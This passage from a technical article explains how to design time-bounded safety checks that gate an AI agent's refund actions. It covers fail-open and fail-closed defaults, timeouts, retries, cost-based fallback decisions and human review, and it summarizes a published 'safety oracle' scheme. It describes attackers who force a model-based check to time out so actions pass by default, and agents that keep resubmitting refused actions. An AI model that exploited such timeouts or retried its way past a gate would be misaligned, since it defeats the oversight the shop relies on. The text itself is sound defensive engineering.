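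Newer products for controlling agents also differ in how they handle failed checks. Databricks, which sells a data platform, denies an action if an error occurs in one of its service policies. Guards from Grafana, a maker of monitoring software, fail open by default. Aperture lets the customer choose, and Cisco's DefenseClaw has separate settings for different types of failure.

Per-hook settings such as `onFailure` and `failClosed` let developers give a gate the right behaviour, but only if they know about the settings. If hooks failed closed by default and a developer forgot to exempt a formatter, the agent would stop at the formatter's first crash and the developer would correct the setting that day. If hooks fail open by default and a developer forgets to protect a gate, an error notice may appear, but the agent keeps working and the developer may not notice until money is missing. This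 is Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for fail-safe defaults, and it favours failing closed for hooks that run before an action. However, people whose agents keep locking up may turn off hooks altogether. The Cursor user with the locked command line mentioned that option and rejected it for safety reasons, but others may choose it.

Whether blocking is the cautious choice depends on when the hook runs. Claude Code can run a hook when the agent is about to finish, for example to confirm that all tests pass. Blocking at that point sends the agent back to work. If the hook itself is broken, the agent cannot repair it and would keep working for no reason, so `onFailure` has no effect there.

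## How to build a bounded check

The six-line refund check reads the clock, a shared table and another company's web service, and it has no time limit or default decision. A bounded version needs a function that collects facts until its time runs out, a function that computes a verdict from those facts, and a timer that runs outside both. Most of the advice on time limits below comes from the Amazon Builders' Library and Google's books on site reliability. Both discuss ordinary web services, but a check that waits for a fraud score has the same problems.

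### Separating the facts from the rules

The shop's rules go into a function that makes no calls and reads nothing except its arguments:

```python
def decide(refund, facts, policy):
    if facts["refunds_today"] >= 3 or not facts["card_matches"]:
        return "deny"
    if facts["score"] == "unavailable":
        verdict = policy.default_for(refund)
    else:
        verdict = "allow" if facts["score"] <= 0.8 else "deny"
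    if verdict == "allow" and facts["hour"] >= 22 and refund.amount > 100:
        return "ask"
    return verdict
```

The score can have the value "unavailable", so a missing score leads to a rule that somebody wrote and tested. A customer who has already had three refunds gets "deny" whether or not the score arrived, because the other facts are enough to decide. The night rule comes last so that it also covers refunds that pass by default. If it came before the default, refunds after ten o'clock would not need approval during an outage.

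The shop's own database can fail too, so a full version would treat the other facts the same way. Python gives some protection if a case is forgotten, because comparing the text "unavailable" with a number raises an error. The check then crashes, and the enforcement point applies its default. In JavaScript the same comparison is false, so a rule that blocks scores above 0.8 would let the refund through.

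The outer part gathers the facts, calls `decide` and writes a record:

```python
def check(refund, deadline):
    facts = gather(refund, deadline - 0.05)   # keep 50 ms for the rest
    verdict = decide(refund, facts, POLICY)
    record(refund, POLICY.version, facts, verdict)
    return verdict
```

Writing the record to a remote log would add another external call, so the check should write it to the local disk and let a separate program copy it elsewhere. The record should also include the reason any fact is missing (no reply, connection refused, unreadable answer).

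### Fetching facts before anyone needs them

An external call is safest when it finishes before the agent proposes the refund. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* gives an example from Amazon's rented servers, which need signed credentials to use other services. Amazon sends new credentials to every server ahead of time, and they stay valid for many hours, so the servers keep working if the delivery system fails for a while.

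The shop could request the fraud score when the customer opens the chat. If the agent takes a minute to find the order and read the complaint, the fraud service has a minute to respond instead of a fraction of a second. The shop stores the score with its arrival time, and `decide` computes the score's age from the recorded times, so a replay also gives the same result for whether the score had expired.

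A single expiry time forces a choice between using old scores and fetching new ones often. Slides from USENIX's SREcon21 conference describe using two limits. After the soft limit, say ten minutes, the program still uses the stored value but fetches a new one in the background. After the hard limit, say an hour, it stops using the old value and treats the score as "unavailable". A customer whose score arrived just before an outage can still get refunds for up to an hour.

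The slides also suggest using notifications to update or delete stored values. If a customer's password or payment card changes, the shop should delete the score at once. This removes much of the risk that a thief will benefit from the real customer's good score, provided the shop notices the change. The shop will still need to make some calls at decision time, for example when a customer asks for a refund in the first second of a chat.

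### Setting the time limits

The earlier examples gave the check four seconds, which is enough for a slow model, but a check that needs only a score can have a much shorter timeout. AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* recommends first deciding what share of calls that would have succeeded it is acceptable to cut off. A team that accepts 0.1% sets the timeout to the time within which 99.9% of calls finish.

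Suppose 1% of calls to the fraud service take longer than 300 milliseconds. With a timeout of 300 ms and one retry, the check needs:

300 (first call) + 50 (pause) + 300 (second call) + 50 (rules and record) = 700 ms

One retry leaves 0.01% of refunds without a score if delays are independent, and nearly all of them during an outage. A more realistic estimate includes both kinds of delay. If the service is down 0.1% of the time and the other 0.9% of slow calls are independent, a retry reduces the independent failures to about 0.008% of refunds but doesn't help during outages, so about 0.11% of refunds still have no score. That is about a ninth of the rate without a retry, but eleven times the rate if all delays were independent. A third attempt would gain almost nothing, because outages cause most of the remaining failures.

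```python
def fetch_score(customer, deadline):
    for pause in (0.05, 0):
        left = deadline - monotonic()
        if left <= 0:
            break
        reply = call(FRAUD_URL, customer, limit=min(0.3, left))
        if reply.ok and 0 <= reply.score <= 1:
            return reply.score
        if not reply.worth_retrying:
            break
        sleep(random() * pause)
    return "unavailable"
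```

The function `monotonic` returns a count of seconds that only goes up. A deadline based on the ordinary clock could jump when the machine corrects its time.

The `limit` has to cover the whole exchange, but many libraries don't offer a timeout that does. The timeout in Python's Requests limits the wait for a connection and then each gap between pieces of the reply. A server that sends one byte every 200 ms never triggers a 300 ms timeout, however long the full reply takes. AWS warns that some timeouts also leave out looking up the server's address or setting up encryption. A timeout that does include setup can be too short. One Amazon system had a timeout of about 20 ms that included opening a secure connection, so some calls failed after every software release, when new servers had no connections yet. The engineers eventually had each server open its connections before it took any traffic.

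A generous time limit can turn a small fault into a large one. In an example from Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a service has 1,000 threads, each able to handle one request at a time, and receives 1,000 requests per second that take 0.1 seconds each. It normally uses 100 threads. Then 5% of requests stop completing, and each holds its thread until a deadline of 100 seconds:

threads needed = 50 × 100 + 950 × 0.1 = 5,095

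The service has only 1,000 threads, so it can handle 19.6% of its requests, and a fault that affected 5% of requests makes about 80% fail. With a one-second deadline, it would need 145 threads, and only the original 5% would fail.

### Passing the deadline on

A service does not know how long its caller will wait unless the caller sends a deadline with the request. Google recommends setting one deadline at the top of the call chain and passing it down. If the first server allows 30 seconds and spends seven before calling a second, the second has 23 seconds left. If the second spends four before calling a third, the third has 19.

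If a server doesn't pass on the caller's remaining time when it calls another server, that server may work on a request that nobody is waiting for. In one of Google's examples, a caller allows ten seconds for a request. The server it calls uses eight of them, then calls another server with a fixed limit of 20 seconds instead of the two that remain. That server starts work five seconds later, three seconds after the original caller gave up.

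The refund check should send the fraud service the time remaining, such as "300 ms", instead of a time of day, because the two companies' clocks may differ. The fraud service can then drop requests that have waited too long in its queue, which helps it recover from overload. It may ignore the time limit, so the shop still has to enforce the limit itself.

### A timer outside the code

A timer inside the check can fail along with the check, as when a bad text pattern holds up every thread in a Python process. The enforcement point should therefore run the check in a separate process and keep the time itself:

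```python
def enforce(refund):
    deadline = monotonic() + 0.7
    worker = run_in_process(check, refund, deadline)
    verdict = worker.answer(until=deadline)   # None if late or crashed
    if verdict not in ("allow", "deny", "ask"):
        worker.kill()
        verdict = DEFAULTS[refund.kind]
    return settle(refund.id, verdict)
```

Starting a process takes time, so in practice the enforcement point would keep several ready. It holds `DEFAULTS`, a short table, in its own memory because a default stored in a database could be unavailable when the database fails. This table should be stricter than the default inside `decide`, which applies when only the score is missing and the check still has the card match and the customer's refund count. If the whole check crashes, the enforcement point has none of this information, so it should deny the refund.

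Killing the process matters because the work doesn't stop when the program gives up on an answer. In Python, a program can wait 0.3 seconds for a result from another thread and then move on, but the thread keeps waiting for the fraud service. After 50 such refunds, all 50 of the shop's worker threads could be stuck, even though every customer got a quick answer. To stop the work, the program has to close the connection or end the process. Google recommends passing the cancellation to every service involved, so that none keeps working on a result nobody will use.

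An answer can still arrive after the deadline. If the enforcement point has denied a refund and "allow" arrives 20 ms later, applying it would leave the agent and the payment system with different verdicts. The `settle` function prevents this by storing the first verdict for each refund and always returning that one. The shop can still store a late fraud score with its arrival time and use it if the customer makes a new request.

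### Retries during an outage

AWS calls retries "selfish" because the caller takes more of the server's time to improve its own chances of success. That works while failures are rare, but retries can prolong an overload, as they did in the example of the 1,000 restarting copies.

Retries at several levels also multiply. AWS gives the example of five services that call one another in a chain, with three tries at each. One customer request can reach the database at the bottom 3⁵ = 243 times. The shop could make this mistake without noticing. If the HTTP library tries three times, the check tries twice and the agent proposes the refund three times, one complaint produces 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 calls. Only one level should retry. Here that is the check, so the shop should switch off retries in the library and stop the agent from resubmitting.

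The check should retry only faults that may be temporary, such as a timeout or an "overloaded" reply. If the service rejects a request as malformed, it will reject the same request again. It also helps to limit the total number of retries. Google suggests a budget of, for example, 60 retries a minute for each process. At ten refunds a second, retrying every check once during an outage would add 600 calls a minute and double the load on the fraud service. If one process makes all the calls, this budget limits the increase to 10%.

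Programs that can wait longer, such as the one that refreshes scores in the background, should lengthen the pause after each failure and choose it at random:

pause = random value between 0 and min(cap, base × 2ⁿ)

Here n is the number of earlier retries. With a base of 0.1 seconds and a cap of ten seconds, the pause is at most 0.1 seconds at first, 0.8 seconds after three retries, and ten seconds after seven or more. The growing part of the formula is exponential backoff and the random part is jitter. Without jitter, a thousand programs that failed together would all retry together. An update to Brooker's *Exponential Backoff And Jitter* says most of AWS's software development kits now support both. Jitter adds randomness only to the part of the check that gathers facts. It can affect whether a score arrives, which the record shows, but not what `decide` does with the record.

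### Whether the shop needs a circuit breaker

A circuit breaker counts recent failures and, once there are too many, stops calling the service for a while and returns the default decision instead. After a pause, it usually lets a few calls through to test whether the service has recovered. This keeps callers from waiting on a failing service and reduces the load on that service.

Brooker (2022), in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, objects that large services usually fail only in part. Imagine a database that keeps customers A to H on one machine, I to R on a second and S to Z on a third. If the first machine is overloaded, opening the breaker also cuts off customers on the other two, while leaving it closed helps no one. To cut off only the customers on the first machine, the caller would have to know how the service divides its data, and Brooker argues that callers mostly should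 not know this. AWS adds that breakers can slow recovery and are hard to test because they give a system a second way of behaving. It prefers to limit retries.

The refund check's short deadline already provides most of the protection a circuit breaker would. If the fraud service stops responding, each check occupies a worker for at most 0.7 seconds, so ten refunds a second occupy at most seven of the shop's 50 workers. A breaker would free those seven workers and shorten each customer's wait by about half a second.

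A circuit breaker would also create a new risk. If five timeouts in a row opened it for 30 seconds, a fraudster who can cause timeouts could open it on purpose, and every customer's refund would then get the default decision. The shop is better off with a retry budget and no breaker, unless it has many more refunds or a much slower service.

### Choosing the default by expected cost

When no score arrives, either default can be wrong. Let p be the chance that an unchecked action is bad, H the harm it does, and B the cost of blocking a good one. Allowing costs pH on average. Blocking costs (1 − p)B, since it does harm only when the action was good. Allowing is cheaper only if:

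pH < (1 − p)B

Suppose that one refund request in 500 is fraudulent and that a wrong block costs the shop $5 in staff time and goodwill.

| Action without a verdict | p | Cost of allowing | Cost of blocking | Cheaper default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund of $400 | 0.002 | $0.80 | $4.99 | allow |
| Transfer of $50,000 | 0.002 | $100 | $4.99 | deny |
| Refund of $400, customer can cause the timeout | 0.5 | $200 | $2.50 | deny |
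| Freeze of a stolen account (H = $20, B = $500) | 0.1 | $2 | $450 | allow |

With p = 0.002 and B = $5, the two costs are equal at $2,495. Fraud researchers use the same reasoning for ordinary decisions. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020) derives a separate threshold for each transaction from what a mistake on it would cost.

The figure for p is easy to get wrong, because it has to be the chance of fraud given that the check failed. Suppose honest customers' calls time out 0.2% of the time, while fraudsters have learned to write complaints that always cause a timeout. Then among timeouts:

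p = 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.998 × 0.002) ≈ 0.5

Half of the unchecked refunds are fraudulent, although only one request in 500 is. Making the service more reliable raises p, because honest timeouts become rarer. If retries cut them to 0.01% of honest calls, about 95% of the remaining timeouts come from fraudsters. Blocking can cost less than allowing even when few fraudsters know the trick. If one in 50 does, and 0.2% of honest calls time out, p is about 2%. Allowing a $400 refund then costs $8.61 on average, and blocking it costs $4.89.

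Kubewarden's *Threat Model*, a security guide for Kubernetes, describes an attacker who submits work so complex that the check times out. It recommends failing closed and authenticating callers. Kubernetes (2022) notes that failing closed makes all deployments fail while the check is not responding.

The lower p may be right for a check that reads only a stored score, because the customer has little influence over its timing. A model that reads the complaint needs the higher p. During a general outage every customer's call times out, so p falls back towards 0.002 until fraudsters notice the outage and exploit it. The shop can cap that loss, for example by denying further refunds once it has paid $5,000 by default in an hour.

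### A cheaper check in between

The shop can use a simpler check when the full one fails. *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too*, a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, recommends considering this and choosing the default separately for each kind of action. For refunds, the simpler check might allow small sums to people who have been customers for more than a year.

Amazon's experience shows the danger of such fallbacks. Around 2001, its website began to show delivery times, which each web server read from a local store. If the store failed, the server queried the main database. This worked for months, until all the stores failed at about the same time and every server queried the database at once. The database locked up, the whole website went down, and the warehouses that used the same database stopped worldwide. Without the fallback, the website would only have stopped showing delivery times.

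Amazon's engineers concluded that a fallback should run all the time or not exist. The shop can follow this advice by computing the simple verdict for every refund, with or without a score, and recording both verdicts. The simple rules use only facts that the check already has, so an outage adds no load. The shop can also use the records to see how often the two verdicts disagree on ordinary days, and from that estimate how much fraud the simple rules would miss.

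### A published scheme for agents

*The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for AI agents. A separate component, called a safety oracle, scores each proposed action and reports how uncertain it is. An enforcement layer turns the score into a verdict. If the oracle takes too long, the layer blocks high-risk actions and creates a case for urgent review. It may let lower-risk actions pass, but must log them and refer them for review. After repeated timeouts, a circuit breaker moves the whole system into a degraded mode.

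The scheme lets the operator set the boundary between high and low risk, but it counts irreversible operations as high-risk. A refund that the shop cannot recover would therefore wait, however small. Under the cost rule, a $400 refund passes when customers can't cause the timeout, because blocking it would cost six times as much as allowing it. Counting everything irreversible as high-risk is simpler and doesn't require an estimate of p, which a new shop may not have. The cost rule is better for a business with enough records to make that estimate.

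Malomgré and Simoens's design for handling a slow or missing oracle is reasonable, but they did not test what happens on a timeout. One of their two demonstrations corrects a learned scoring function and involves no running agent. In the other, an assistant drafts replies to patients. The enforcement layer at first referred nine of 15 invented cases for review, and after two updates it referred none. It referred those nine because their scores were uncertain or insufficiently audited, and the oracle always answered.

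### Asking a person

"Ask" is a third possible default. If a review costs $3 and the reviewer is nearly always right, the shop should ask whenever $3 is less than both pH and (1 − p)B. With the figures above, the shop should allow refunds below $1,500 and ask about larger ones.

Reviewers are scarce in the situation that creates the most questions. At ten refunds a second, an outage would send them 36,000 cases an hour. At a minute per case, the shop would need 600 reviewers. If it asks only about refunds above $1,500, and these make up 1% of the total, it would need six.

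The check returns "ask" within its 700 ms, and the request to the person then has a separate deadline, perhaps two hours during the day or mid-morning for requests sent at night. If nobody answers by then, the verdict is "deny" and the customer gets an explanation. The `settle` function that discards late verdicts can also discard late approvals.

An approval should apply only to the exact amount, order and card that the person saw. Otherwise the agent could get approval for $150 and then pay $1,500. Facts can also change while the request waits, so the enforcement point should run the check again after the approval, using current facts, including the approval. If another refund for the same order went out in the meantime, the second run will catch it.

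### Refusals that do not start a loop

The model reads a refusal as the result of its tool call, and a vague one such as "error" invites another attempt, much as faulty tools did in the earlier experiments. The refusal should therefore tell the model whether the answer is final and what it can do instead:

```json
{"verdict": "deny", "reason": "card_not_on_order", "final": true,
 "next": "Offer a refund to the card the customer paid with."}

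{"verdict": "deny", "reason": "check_unavailable", "final": false,
 "next": "Do not resubmit. The shop will retry and email the customer."}
```

The second message is true only if the shop retries, for instance by keeping the refund in a queue until the fraud service recovers. Neither message contains the score or the threshold, because the agent might repeat them to a fraudster.

A model can ignore instructions, so they cannot be the only protection. If the agent proposes the same refund for the same order again, the enforcement point should return the stored verdict without calling the fraud service. It should treat a card reversal or store credit for that order as the same request. After a few refusals, it can end the agent's turn, as Codex does.

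### Actions that stop halfway

Sometimes the check allows a refund but the payment system doesn't respond, so the money may or may not have moved. AWS's *Challenges with distributed systems* explains that in such systems it is not always possible to know whether something failed. Paying again could refund the customer twice, but giving up could leave them with nothing.

The usual solution is an idempotency key, a label that the payment system stores with each payment. If a second request arrives with the same label, the system returns the first result and doesn't pay again. The label has to identify the refund, as in "order 5512, refund 1", because a new label for every attempt would give no protection against paying twice.

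Two refunds that arrive together can still exceed the daily limit, because both checks may read the same count. To prevent this, the gathering step can reserve a place by having the database read the count and add one in a single step that no other request can interrupt. The shop cancels the reservation if the verdict is "deny", and lets it expire if the check crashes before the shop can cancel it.

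A task with several actions can stop partway through. Suppose the agent cancels an order, refunds the customer and then tries to book a courier to collect the kettle, but the check on the courier booking times out. If the booking is denied, the customer keeps both the refund and the kettle. The shop could check all three actions before the first one runs, and put the refund last because it is the hardest to undo. Where that isn't possible, the value of B for a later step should include the harm of leaving the job half done, which may change the default from "deny" to "ask".

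### Tests and an alarm

Replay is the easiest test. Engineers run `decide` on several thousand recorded refunds and expect every verdict to match.

Replay covers only faults that have already happened, so the engineers also need a fake fraud service that misbehaves on command:

| Fault | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Accepts the connection and never replies | Default within 700 ms |
| Sends one byte every 200 ms | Default within 700 ms |
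| Refuses the connection | Default almost at once |
| Replies after 900 ms | Default stands, late score does not change it |
| Returns an error page, no score, or a score of 7 | "Unavailable", then the default |
| Check crashes or loops forever | Enforcement point kills it and applies its own default |
| Payment system pays but does not confirm | One payment after a retry |
| Two refunds arrive when one place is left | One "allow" and one "deny" |

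Google recommends testing with a service that never responds as well as one that is down. The tests should also include several kinds of malformed reply. Python's JSON reader accepts NaN ("not a number"), for example, and any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. The original rule denied refunds with a score above 0.8, so it would allow a refund with a score of NaN. The new code rejects NaN because it is not between 0 and 1.

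The engineers should repeat these tests regularly under the load of a busy day, and run some of them in the live system with test refunds. A default decision may go unused for months, and Google notes that code that never runs often does not work.

In daily operation, the shop should monitor the share of verdicts that are defaults. AWS similarly sets alarms on the rate of retries, and tianpan.co recommends counting every action that passes because a check timed out. At ten refunds a second, the shop makes 3,000 checks in five minutes, of which about three should end in a default. An alarm at 1%, or 30 defaults, would go off within a minute of a complete outage and almost never by chance. A fraudster who slows down only their own refunds would barely change the overall share, so the shop also needs a count of defaults for each customer.

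A shop with 50 refunds a day can't learn much from percentages. It could send a test refund through the check every minute and raise an alarm after three defaults in a row.

If the check stops running, it produces no defaults, so this alarm does not go off. The shop should therefore compare the payment system's list of refunds with the recorded verdicts every hour. Any refund without a matching "allow" bypassed the check.
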